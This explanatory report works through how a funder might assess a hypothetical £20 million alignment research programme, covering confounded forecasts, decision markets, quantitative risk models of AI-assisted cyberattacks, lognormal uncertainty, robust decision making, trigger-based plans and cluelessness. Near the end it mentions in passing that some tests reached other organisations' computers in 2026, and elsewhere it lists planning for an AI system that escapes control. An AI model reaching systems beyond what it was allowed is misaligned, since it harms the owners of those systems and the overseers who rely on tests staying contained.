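The error can also make a programme look better than it is. If careful governments create the fund in 80% of safe worlds and 20% of dangerous ones, the risk is 4.5% with the fund and 16.4% without it. The fund then appears to cut the risk by about 12 percentage points, mostly because governments that pay for alignment research tend to be careful about other things.

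Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, compares this with the evidence on vitamin D. People with high levels are about 44% less likely to die in a given year than people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself might reduce deaths only a little.

The figures from the biorisk study may have this problem too. If AI matches top virologists, it has probably improved in other ways, so the rise to 1.5% isn't necessarily the effect of that one ability. A world where the major economies have agreed to screen DNA orders may also be more alert to pandemics in general.

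One remedy is to ask forecasters for the risk with and without the fund, first assuming that AI turns out to be dangerous and then assuming that it turns out to be safe. The assessor then averages the two estimates with the fund and the two without it, using the same 50:50 weights both times, and gets the correct risks of 8.8% with the fund and 11% without it. This only works for differences between the two kinds of world that the assessor has thought of.

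The assessor can ask forecasters to suppose that the funder has approved the programme and that a lottery then decides whether it goes ahead. They forecast the risk under each lottery result. The result gives no information about the state of the world, so any difference between the two forecasts must come from the programme. In a survey, the lottery can be imaginary, but then nobody can score the forecasts, and some forecasters may forget about the lottery.

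### Decision markets and real lotteries

In a decision market, traders bet on what would happen under each option, such as whether a grant would lead to a method that developers use. The funder uses the prices to help it choose, then refunds all bets on the options it didn't choose. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that institutions use such markets to inform decisions, and later called their use in government futarchy.

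If a funder refunds trades on the projects it rejects, a trader can profit by misleading it. Suppose each project's contracts pay £1 if it succeeds. Everyone knows that project A has a 60% chance of success, and its contracts cost 60p. Project B's contracts cost 30p, but one trader knows that its chance is really 50%. If she buys until the price reaches 50p, the funder still picks A and refunds her money. If she keeps buying until the price is just over 60p, the funder picks B, the worse project, and she has paid about 45p on average for contracts worth 50p. *Carroll Mechanisms* cites a proof that in certain decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit this way.

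Traders who are honest but uncertain can also distort prices. Dynomight imagines coin A, which lands heads 60% of the time, and coin B, which has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. Only the coin with the higher market price is flipped, and trades on the other are refunded. A is more likely to land heads, but people will pay more for B if they expect to learn which kind of coin it is before the market closes. If B always lands heads, they win, and if it always lands tails, its price drops and they get their money back. When someone ran this as a real market, B's price rose far above A's until traders learned which kind of coin B was.

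Hanson agrees in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices go wrong in such cases, but thinks that institutions can avoid them. The problem arises when new information appears after people trade but before someone decides. He would let insiders trade, so that prices reflect what they know, and announce the time of the decision just beforehand. If the timing is uncertain, the market can offer "wait" as a third option at each possible decision time.

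A commenter on Dynomight's post made a narrower defence. A trader who expects a refund can safely overpay for an unlikely option, but has to be careful once the price is high enough for the option to win. So the market might still pick the best option even if the other prices are nonsense. That may be good enough for a funder with one grant to give, but it is less useful to an assessor who needs to know how much a programme achieves, because that estimate depends on the price of the losing option.

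Dynomight concludes that we should have more conditional markets but treat their prices like observational statistics. He argues that no payout formula can fix these markets as long as low prices lead to refunds. Making the decision partly by a real lottery can fix them. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that this randomness can give traders a reason to report honestly, even if the better options get most of the probability.

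*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a way to run bets on whether scientific results will hold up when someone repeats the experiment, even though repeating every study would cost too much. Each study might have a 5% chance of being chosen for repetition. Bets on the chosen studies pay 20 times what they would if every study were repeated, and bets on the others pay nothing. Traders therefore do as well on average, and have no reason to concentrate on studies that seem likely to be chosen.

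A funder might find it hard to defend giving money at random to projects it had rejected. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly cancelling about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept, which costs less. The two-worlds example shows that the bets would then have to be conditional on the cancellation being random. If a lottery cancels 5% of the funds that governments would have created, the risk is 16.4% where the fund is cancelled and 13.1% where it goes ahead, which correctly shows that the fund cuts risk by a fifth. But if we combine the cancelled funds with the cases in which governments never wanted one, the risk without a fund is 6.1%, and the fund looks harmful again.

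The lottery works only for decisions the funder controls. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* wanted to know his chances if Apple sued him, and pointed out that he couldn't make Apple decide by lottery. Similarly, a funder can randomly cancel some of its own grants, but it can't make a developer choose at random how to train its next system.

The assessor of the £20 million programme therefore uses an imaginary lottery in all three questions. Suppose the forecasters' median answers to the third question are 8% with the programme and 3% without it. These are close to the 8% and 2.4% implied by the assessor's own figures, so the estimate stays at 0.5 basis points before harms. If the medians had been 8% and 7%, the assessor would have had to ask the forecasters who they expected to do the work without the programme.

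## Calculating the net effect and how far to trust it

The assessor of the £20 million programme now has a figure for each step and can combine them. The figures are all still invented.

| Step | Basis points of risk removed |
|---|---|
| Gross benefit, from the theory of change | 1 |
| After taking out what would have happened anyway (additionality of 0.5) | 0.5 |
| After developers respond by taking more risk (an offset of 30%) | 0.35 |
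| After half a day of acceleration (0.17 basis points of harm) | 0.18 |

That comes to about £109 million per basis point, compared with £40 million before subtracting any harm. The order of the steps matters. Subtracting the acceleration first and then taking off 30% would have given 0.23 basis points, because the developers' extra risk-taking would have cancelled part of the harm from acceleration.

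Each day of acceleration adds 0.33 basis points of risk, so the programme does more harm than good if it brings dangerous systems forward by more than 1.05 days. The assessor guesses that it brings them forward by half a day. Christiano and Habryka both knew the field well, yet their estimates for ChatGPT differed by a factor of about eight, so it would not be surprising if the assessor's guess were wrong by a factor of two. The estimated net benefit of 0.18 basis points does not reflect this uncertainty.

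### How risk modellers handle uncertain inputs

Nuclear engineers have faced the same difficulty for decades. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the first large attempt to calculate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex machine was the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. It broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, gave each one a probability, and combined those probabilities.

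Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt this approach to AI. They work at SaferAI, a research organisation, and have mostly tried the method on cyberattacks. It has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Combining every type of attacker, target and method of attack gives 560 possibilities, so the modellers keep a few that are common, realistic and likely to change because of AI.
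2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate each of these for a world without AI, using past incidents.
4. Pick indicators of what AI can do, which at present usually means benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each estimate would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
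6. Combine the answers into a range for the total yearly damage.

For step 3, Murray and colleagues have an outside expert review the estimates. They once tested whether a reviewer was paying attention by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. They tested only one reviewer, but any assessor could copy the test with almost no effort.

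Step 6 uses a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of events joined by arrows. Each event has a probability that depends on the events with arrows pointing to it. For example, the chance that a thief copies a company's files depends on whether the thief has got into its computers. If several events share a cause, such as the thief's skill, the modeller can add that cause to the diagram with an arrow to each event.

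The experts give a range for each input to the network. A Monte Carlo simulation picks a random value from each range, with likelier values coming up more often, and calculates the damage. It does this thousands of times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. Murray and colleagues take all the values in one run from the same expert, so they never multiply one person's estimate by another's.

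Experts tend to give their most likely value when asked for a best guess, and this can be far from their average. For quantities with no natural upper limit, the method estimates the average as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If an expert thinks that 1 is the most likely value but that anything from 0 to 20 is possible, the average of the expert's estimate is 4. Someone who used only the best guess of 1 would underestimate this input by a factor of four.

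### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to model nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Few people do this because it takes so much work. For ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then go through them all again after a discussion. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part.

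For the other eight models, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware model, where they could compare the two, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and the human experts expected a much larger rise in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large.

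In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage, most of all for amateur phishing. Surprisingly, expected damage fell in the other two, which cover state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Murray and colleagues identify a second cause in how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. The estimates for a world without AI had long upper tails, meaning small chances of very large values, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. Cutting off an upper tail lowers the average even if nothing else changes, so this may account for part of the fall.

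The models leave out much that would matter to a funder. They assume that attackers can get past an AI company's safeguards and that defenders don't improve. They count only financial losses, can't cover attacks nobody has thought of, and don't account for more criminals joining in as attacks become more likely to succeed. The experts gave ranges for average damage, which don't show how bad the rare worst attacks could be, so Murray and colleagues think someone should model those separately. They also advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

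An alignment programme is harder to model than ransomware, which at least has a record of past attacks. The engineers' methods also assume that someone can list most of the ways a machine might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes that assumption as a poor fit for systems that do almost anything in almost any setting. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced AI models calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no agreement on what that is. An assessor with one £20 million programme to judge probably doesn't need the full set of methods. The most useful part to borrow is replacing each single figure with a range.

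### A programme that probably helps but does harm on average

Suppose the assessor thinks the acceleration is equally likely to be above or below half a day, and is 90% sure it lies between 0.05 and 5 days. A lognormal distribution suits this belief because it makes a tenfold overestimate as likely as a tenfold underestimate.

The programme helps whenever the acceleration is below 1.05 days, and the chance of that is 70%. But the average acceleration is well above half a day, because the high values are much further from the middle than the low ones. The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ measures the spread. Here σ is ln 10 divided by 1.645, or 1.4, which gives a mean of 1.33 days. The expected effect is therefore:

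0.35 − (1.33 × 0.33) = −0.09 basis points

So the programme has a 70% chance of reducing the risk but still increases it on average, because it can remove at most 0.35 basis points, while ten days of acceleration would add 3.3.

About 40% of the average acceleration comes from the 5% of cases above five days. If the assessor capped the acceleration from any single programme at five days, the expected effect would be almost exactly zero. The width of the range matters just as much. If the assessor is 90% sure that the true figure is within a factor of seven of half a day, the expected effect is slightly positive. Widening the range to a factor of eight makes it slightly negative, and nobody can judge such things precisely enough to choose between the two.

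The assessor can at least check whether the extreme cases resemble anything that has happened. This distribution gives a 1 in 500 chance of four weeks or more. Four weeks is the low end of RLHF's effect if Habryka is right about ChatGPT's effect and RLHF was responsible for half of it. One programme in 500 having an effect as large as RLHF's doesn't seem absurd, but it doesn't seem well supported either, and Christiano would presumably think that estimate too high.

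The calculation has so far treated the half-day as a median, but the assessor earlier justified it as a 5% chance of gaining ten days, which makes it a mean. If it is the mean and the spread is unchanged, the median is only 0.19 days. The programme then has an 89% chance of helping, and its expected effect returns to +0.18. An expert who writes "half a day" on a form could mean either, so assessors need to ask on the form which one is meant.

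The benefit is uncertain too. Suppose it has a median of 0.35 basis points and is just as spread out as the acceleration, with a 90% range from 0.035 to 3.5, and that the two are independent. The chance that the programme helps falls to 65%, since there are now more ways for it to disappoint. But the average benefit rises to 0.93 basis points, and the expected effect becomes:

0.93 − 0.44 = +0.49 basis points

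The programme looks much better because the assessor has admitted to knowing less about the benefit, which should make a funder suspicious. Greater uncertainty raises the average because the benefit can't fall below zero in this calculation but can be many times larger than expected. The arithmetic is right if the very large benefits are real possibilities, but even doubling the chance of success at all three links in the theory of change, to 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5, would bring the benefit to only 2.8 basis points. The top of the range, 3.5, is the most optimistic expert's answer of 5 after the 30% offset. The top 5% of cases are therefore higher than anyone on the panel expected, and they account for 40% of the average benefit.

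The assumption that benefit and harm are independent is also doubtful, because both depend on developers adopting the method. A correlation between them doesn't change the expected effect, since the average of a difference is the difference of the averages, but it does change the probability that the programme helps. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the benefit and the acceleration, that probability goes back up to 70%.

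### What to report besides one number

These are the results so far:

| What the assessor treats as uncertain | Chance that the programme helps | Expected effect, in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not calculated | +0.18 |
| Acceleration, with a median of half a day | 70% | −0.09 |
| Acceleration, with a mean of half a day | 89% | +0.18 |
| Acceleration and benefit, with medians of half a day and 0.35 basis points | 65% | +0.49 |

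A funder who saw only one of these rows would be badly informed. The first and third rows have the same expected effect, but only the third shows a one-in-nine chance of doing harm. The second and fourth support opposite decisions about whether to fund the programme, and the chance that it helps is lower in the row that favours funding it.

Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount. In the version where both benefit and acceleration are uncertain, the programme has about an 18% chance of removing more than 1 basis point of risk and about a 6% chance of adding more than 1. These figures are easier to debate than an average of 0.49 because people can describe the cases behind them. The programme could remove that much risk by producing a method that most developers adopt and that works on the most capable systems, and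 it could add that much through a discovery that makes AI products much easier to sell.

The assessor should also report the break-even point, which doesn't depend on anyone's distribution. For acceleration, it is 1.05 days if the benefit is 0.35. A reader who thinks the programme would gain developers an hour can then see that the harm is too small to matter, and one who thinks it would gain them a week can see that the programme is a mistake.

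If capping the extreme cases changes the sign of the expected effect, the institution must report that and describe what would have to happen in those cases.

### Which inputs to research first

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs to see how much the result moves. Here the assessor changes one at a time and keeps the others at their original values. Most of the ranges come from alternatives that the assessor has already considered:

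| Input | Original figure | Range, from worst to best | Net effect over that range | Sign turns at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a usable method | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.01 to 0.36 | 0.095 |
| Chance that developers adopt it in time | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.52 | −0.08 to 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Additionality | 0.5 | 0.16 to 0.8 | −0.05 to 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Offset from developers taking more risk | 30% | 100% to 0% | −0.17 to 0.33 | 67% |
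| Acceleration | 0.5 days | 5 to 0.05 days | −1.32 to 0.33 | 1.05 days |
| Risk added by each day of acceleration | 0.33 basis points | 0.33 to 0.03 | 0.18 to 0.34 | 0.7 |

Acceleration's bad end is about eight times worse than that of any other input. Murray and colleagues expected something similar in their own models, because a probability can't go above 1, while a quantity such as a number of days or attackers has no upper limit. They would therefore start with the quantities on which experts disagree. Their cyber experts did disagree much more about quantities than about probabilities.

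Changing one input at a time can hide the importance of another. The last row looks harmless only because the assessor's original figure was already the worst one tried. At 0.03 basis points a day, the programme could speed developers up by nearly 13 days before it did net harm, and the expected effect with an uncertain acceleration would be +0.31 instead of −0.09. The assessor chose 0.33 as a precaution. Caution is reasonable, but building it into an average is a poor method because readers of the final figure can't see how much was added. It would be better to use the equally weighted average of the two rates, which makes the expected effect +0.11, and let the funder decide separately how cautious to be.

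An uncertain input is worth researching only if the answer could change what the funder does. The value of information is how much the funder can expect the decision to improve if it learns something before making it. To see how this works, simplify the acceleration to two cases. There is a 90% chance that the programme gains developers a quarter of a day, which leaves a net benefit of 0.27 basis points. There is a 10% chance that it gains them 11 days, which leaves a net harm of 3.32. The expected effect is:

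(0.9 × 0.27) − (0.1 × 3.32) = −0.09

Without further information, the funder should turn the programme down, assuming that the unspent money would do nothing for AI risk. If the funder could learn for certain which case it was in, it would fund the programme in the first case and refuse in the second. The expected benefit would be 0.9 × 0.27 = 0.24 basis points, which is the most that any study of the acceleration could be worth.

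A real study would be less reliable. The funder might pay for a pilot in which researchers train a small model with an early version of the method and test whether its general abilities improve. Suppose the pilot raises the alarm in 80% of the dangerous cases, and also in 10% of the harmless ones. If the funder goes ahead only when there is no alarm, the expected effect is:

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.27) − (0.1 × 0.2 × 3.32) = 0.15

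So the pilot is worth 0.15 basis points. Without it, the funder should refuse the programme, but with it, the funder should go ahead if the pilot goes well. If the pilot caught only half of the dangerous cases, it would be worth 0.05 basis points. If it caught fewer than about a third, it would be worth nothing, because the funder would still have to refuse the programme after a good result.

Paying for a £1 million pilot out of the £20 million might shrink everything the programme does by a twentieth, a loss of less than 0.01 basis points. Starting six months late would do more harm, because it would reduce the programme's head start over other teams. That would lower its additionality from 0.5 to 0.43 and the value of the pilot from 0.15 to 0.11.

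The 80% is probably optimistic for this kind of spillover. A test on a small model would show whether the method makes the model more capable, but Habryka worried that ChatGPT attracted investors, which no laboratory test would have revealed. It might be more informative to ask engineers and product managers whether they would use the method even if it did nothing for safety, and this would take weeks instead of months.

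### How much to spend in total

Assessing a single programme doesn't show a government how large its whole budget should be. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) instead asks what share of national income would be worth spending.

In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending the equivalent of one year's GDP removes half of the removable part, a second year's worth removes half of what is left, and so on. If k is total spending measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk in basis points is:

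50 + (50 × 0.5^k)

Jones values an American life at $10 million, a standard figure in US policy and about 180 times the average American's annual consumption. At that value, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The share is so large because lives are worth so much compared with a year's income. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

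The result depends critically on how well spending is assumed to work, and Jones offers no measurement to support his assumption. His approximate rule is that spending is worthwhile if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5), the number of years available (10), and the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, in years of GDP (0.6). Their product is 3. If spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero.

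To allow for this, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the share of it that could be removed, the effectiveness of spending and other inputs. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the simulations and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. He admitted to Gilson that he couldn't give the exact right number.

Spending never makes things worse in Jones's simulations, because the formula allows it only to lower the risk or leave it unchanged. This is a reasonable simplification for working out how much a good programme would be worth. But a government that took the model's figure of 8.1% of GDP and spent that much on whatever research was available could end up paying for a lot of work that accelerates AI.

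In Jones's main example, spending a year's US GDP, about $29 trillion, removes 25 basis points of risk, at an average of roughly $1.2 trillion each. The hypothetical programme removes a basis point for £109 million, or about $140 million, making it about 8,000 times more cost-effective. The two catastrophes are different, and the first £20 million should be more cost-effective than the last trillion dollars. Still, at £109 million per basis point, £55 billion would remove all 500 basis points of the funder's baseline risk. Either Jones greatly underestimates how much risk money can remove or the assessor greatly overestimates it. For a real programme, the assessor should recheck every link in the theory of change.

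The funder can use Jones's value of a life to convert the programme's effect into money. One basis point is 70 British lives in expectation, or roughly £540 million at $10 million a life. An effect of +0.18 is then worth about £99 million, five times the programme's cost. An effect of −0.09 is a loss of about £50 million on top of the £20 million spent. Doubling the value of a life would double both the gain and the loss, so it can't help the funder decide which estimate of the effect to believe.

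## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be trusted

The hypothetical £20 million programme is expected to add 0.09 basis points of risk, remove 0.18 or remove 0.49, depending on how the assessor describes the uncertainty. The funder can't work out which figure to use by doing more calculations.

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Alignment funding involves all three kinds of disagreement. People disagree about whether an aligned superintelligence would be safe, whether the chance of an existential catastrophe is nearer 20% or 0.12%, and whether to count future generations. The pace of AI progress is also uncertain, and Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

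An expected-value estimate can still be useful when experts disagree about the probabilities. If the same option comes out best whether the chance of large side effects is 5% or 50%, the funder can choose it without resolving the disagreement. The funder can no longer rely on the estimate when the best option changes within the range of probabilities that informed people hold.

### Three options in three scenarios

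Suppose the funder can spend its £20 million on the research programme, on independent testing of finished systems, or, after waiting a year, on computing power for automated alignment research. The assessor scores each option by how many basis points of risk it removes in three scenarios: the programme's side effects are small, they are large, or AI systems soon do most alignment research themselves. The scores are invented and don't follow from the earlier chain of estimates.

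| Option | Small side effects | Large side effects | Research soon automated | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| Independent testing | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.34 |
| Waiting a year | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.20 |

The last column uses probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. For the programme:

(0.6 × 0.9) − (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.46

A funder who trusts those probabilities should pay for the programme, but one who doesn't could compare the regret of each option instead. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice in the situation that arises. If side effects turn out to be large, testing has the highest value, at 0.3, and the programme has a value of −0.5, so choosing the programme gives a regret of 0.8.

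| Option | Small side effects | Large side effects | Research soon automated | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Independent testing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Waiting a year | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |

Testing has the smallest maximum regret. It also has the best worst case, since it removes at least 0.2 basis points whatever happens.

Neither rule needs probabilities, but both can be manipulated. Suppose someone adds an accelerated version of the programme that scores 1.3, −2 and 0.1. None of the rules would choose it, but it raises the regret of testing to 0.9 in the scenario with small side effects. The original programme now has the smallest maximum regret, at 0.8, so it replaces testing as the recommended option. Similarly, anyone who dislikes testing can invent a scenario in which it goes terribly wrong. The assessor should therefore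 fix the lists of options and scenarios before scoring anything.

Working out how likely a scenario has to be before the choice changes is often more useful than estimating its probability. If the other two scenarios are equally likely, the programme beats testing once the chance of small side effects exceeds 47%. If the chance of early automation stays at 20%, the programme wins as long as the chance of large side effects is below about 29%. Waiting beats testing only if the chance of early automation is more than two in three. Experts who would never agree on the probability of small side effects may still agree on whether it is above 47%. If their estimates range from 30% to 70%, expected value can't settle the choice.

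### Robust decision making

Three scenarios are few enough to score by hand, but they leave out most of what could happen. Robust decision making (RDM), a method developed at RAND, uses a computer to test each option against hundreds or thousands of possible futures.

Robust decision making (RDM) grew out of an argument about military simulations. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falklands, sceptics at RAND challenged colleagues who favoured combat models to predict the war. Those colleagues declined because they claimed only that the models offered insight. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the models' predictions. RDM is based on the idea that even a model with untrustworthy predictions can show where a plan would fail.

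Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast this with the usual practice of describing one best-estimate future and planning for it. Prediction can also damage the debate around a decision. Opponents of a policy can attack the forecast behind it and never discuss the policy, which may be sounder than the forecast. The method has five steps:

1. The people involved list their goals, their options, the uncertain factors, and how these affect each other.
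2. Analysts run every option through a model in many different futures.
3. They look for what the futures in which an option fails have in common.
4. They show decision-makers the trade-offs, including how likely those failures would have to be to change the choice.
5. Everyone uses the results to design better options, and the process starts again.

An early study by Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs. They kept only futures consistent with the previous fifty years of economic growth and energy use, and picked 1,611 that were as different from each other as possible. Combining a tax with a subsidy performed well, whether they judged it by its largest regret or by the range of futures in which its regret was low.

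The alignment assessor can do a small version of this on paper, keeping the programme's gross benefit at 1 basis point and the harm from each day of acceleration at 0.33 basis points. The assessor then tries three values for each of the other inputs: additionality of 0.16, 0.5 or 0.8; an offset of 0%, 30% or 100%; and acceleration of 0.05, 0.5 or 5 days. The programme reduces risk in only 10 of the 27 resulting futures.

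In 15 of the 17 failures, either the research speeds up AI by five days or developers use up the whole safety gain. The other two combine the lowest additionality with half a day of acceleration. If the funder could change the plan to limit the worst acceleration to one day, for instance by not publishing results that make models more capable, the programme would reduce risk in 14 of the 27 cases.

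Success in 10 of 27 futures does not mean a 37% chance of success, because the share depends on which futures the assessor chose to test. If the assessor had also tried an acceleration of 0.1 days, the count would have been 16 out of 36, or 44%, with no new evidence. RDM avoids stating probabilities, but whoever chooses the futures can reintroduce them unnoticed by including more futures of one kind. The pattern among the failures depends much less on this choice than the count does.

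### AI policy in 2025 and 2026

Writers on AI policy have recommended these methods much more than they have used them. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* and *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* both call for policies that change as evidence arrives, but neither proposal is a stress test. The essay *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes software that would generate tens of thousands of futures for think tanks to test their plans against, and its author had not seen anyone do this kind of modelling in AI governance. The essay also warns that if several organisations adapt the same model, they may all miss the same thing, whereas at present their mistakes are more likely to differ.

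*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) suggests using RDM for AI companies' safety policies, though it doesn't run a model either. Mengesha notes that most work on AI governance tries to prevent harm, and little of it prepares for prevention failing. Mengesha still thinks prevention dominates the expected-value case for existential risk, but argues that the next pound may do more good if it pays for preparation. An emergency plan for a system that escapes control has some value even in futures where alignment methods don't work, so it belongs on an alignment funder's list of options.

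*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to practical advice. Its authors work at RAND and directed language models that did most of the drafting. It separates policies that are worthwhile whenever powerful AI arrives from those that make sense only if it arrives soon, or only if it doesn't. Its examples of the first kind include expertise inside government and the ability to evaluate AI systems. By that standard, independent testing is worthwhile on any timeline, but the case for holding money back for automated research depends on when powerful AI arrives.

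A common argument for spending more on safety is that preparing too late is far worse than preparing too early. Taken to an extreme, this argument can justify almost any safety budget, and it overlooks the harm from badly designed precautions. The same concern applies to alignment grants, since the funding itself can add to the risk.

### Plans with triggers

The last step of RDM often produces an adaptive plan, with actions to take now, signs to watch for, and further actions to take if those signs appear. A good place to look for the signs is the plan's weakest assumptions, those that could plausibly prove false while the plan is running and would cause the plan to fail if they did.

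For the invented programme, the funder has already agreed to reconsider the remaining money if no developer has tried a prototype by the end of year two. The assessor adds two more triggers:

| Assumption | Sign that it is failing | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects are small | Engineers at a developer say they would use the method even if it did nothing for safety | Hold back unpublished results and review the next payment |
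| The work needs people | AI agents reproduce the programme's latest result within a week | Move money from experiments to measurement and checking |

Sarma and colleagues give examples of events that should make planners reconsider, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against tripwires that set off a fixed response, because AI has already passed many thresholds that would once have seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically after any of them. They add that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee.

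Mengesha proposes firmer commitments. AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans with a public registry, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Those who failed to act when their trigger conditions were met could forfeit a bond. He acknowledges that if triggers are badly set, false alarms will erode credibility and lead to pressure for weaker standards, and missed alarms will let harm build up.

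A funder can combine these approaches. The next payment stops automatically when a trigger is met, but the funder can restart it after a review. Nobody has to predict the right response years ahead, and the money stops even if officials are busy or reluctant to admit a problem.

Triggers can also go off too late to help. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* warns that when everyone involved wants to keep information secret, a sign may become visible only when it is already time to respond. A company that gains a commercial advantage from an alignment method has a strong incentive to keep it secret. The funder needs to arrange access to that information before it pays for the research, and to keep some money and staff free to respond. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly argues that regulators need the resources to act early and scale up their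 response.

### What if nobody can know the sign?

All these methods assume that the assessor can at least score an option within a given scenario, which some philosophers doubt. Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) starts from the fact that nobody can predict most of the consequences of their actions.

Not knowing an action's distant effects often doesn't matter. If you help an old woman across the road, some long chain of accidents might lead to the birth of a dictator, but the same could just as plausibly happen if you don't help her. Greaves argues that we can treat such possibilities as equally likely and ignore them. She calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness.

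Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions, and the reasons are too different to cancel out. Alignment research fits this description because a method might stop a dangerous system or attract investors who speed up the next one. These effects involve different people and mechanisms, so we have no reason to assume that they balance.

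An assessor can represent this with a range of probabilities. Suppose the assessor can say only that the chance of small side effects is between 30% and 70%, with the rest split equally between the other scenarios. The programme is then somewhere between 0.17 basis points worse than testing and 0.22 better. If the two options were exactly equal, improving the programme by 0.01 basis points in every scenario would settle the choice. Here the same improvement doesn't settle it, because the programme could still be either worse or better than testing.

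*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. If so, we can't be sure that the effects cancel out even in the case of the old woman.

According to later work on unawareness, the most important consequence may be one that nobody has thought of. A funder of RLHF research in 2017 is unlikely to have listed, among its possible effects, a chatbot that set off a race between Google and Microsoft, yet that may be its largest effect if Habryka is right. An assessor can't assign a probability to a scenario they haven't thought of, and has no obvious reason to expect the missing benefits and harms to cancel out. On this view, a careful estimate of +0.18 basis points is no reason to believe that the long-run effect is positive.

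Every decision has long-term effects that nobody can estimate. A faster vaccine programme changes who lives, who meets and who is born over centuries, but few people think that health ministries should hesitate for that reason. Refusing to fund alignment research has unknown effects too, so cluelessness gives a public body no reason to prefer either funding or doing nothing. The vaccine programme, though, at least has a large, well-measured benefit to set against the unknowns.

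Another reply is that public bodies have limited responsibilities. The invented funder has to reduce the risk of a catastrophe in the next ten years, and it can do that without knowing how its grants will affect the year 3000. This seems to be the most useful reply for an institution, because a legislature or a board of trustees can set the limits openly. It will not satisfy anyone who thinks the distant future matters most. The problem also remains within those ten years, since the research might speed up AI in that time.

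Some people say that a funder has to act anyway, so it may as well use its best guess. A funder that uses expected value to choose the programme over testing is acting as if the chance of small side effects were above 47%, and it should say so and explain why. A sceptic can answer that acting as if something were true is different from having grounds to believe it, and that the funder should not present its guess as a finding.

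If neither option is better, perhaps either is permissible. The funder could then decide on grounds that don't depend on long-run forecasts, such as who would bear the harm, whether they have agreed to it, and whether the decision can be reversed. Public bodies are used to giving such reasons. For the invented funder, these grounds probably favour testing, provided the tests can't reach other organisations' computers, as some did in 2026.

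It is sensible for a clueless funder to pay for whatever keeps its options open or helps it learn, but these choices are open to the same objection. Tests can reassure developers who should be worried, and research into which alignment methods are dangerous can draw attention to those methods. A funder that takes unawareness seriously would also leave part of its budget uncommitted, since it can't plan a response to a problem that nobody has imagined.

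### Splitting the money, paying in stages and waiting

The funder can split the £20 million between options. Suppose it spends £7.7 million on the programme and £12.3 million on testing, and that each option's effect is proportional to the money spent. The largest regret is then 0.31, compared with 0.5 for testing alone.

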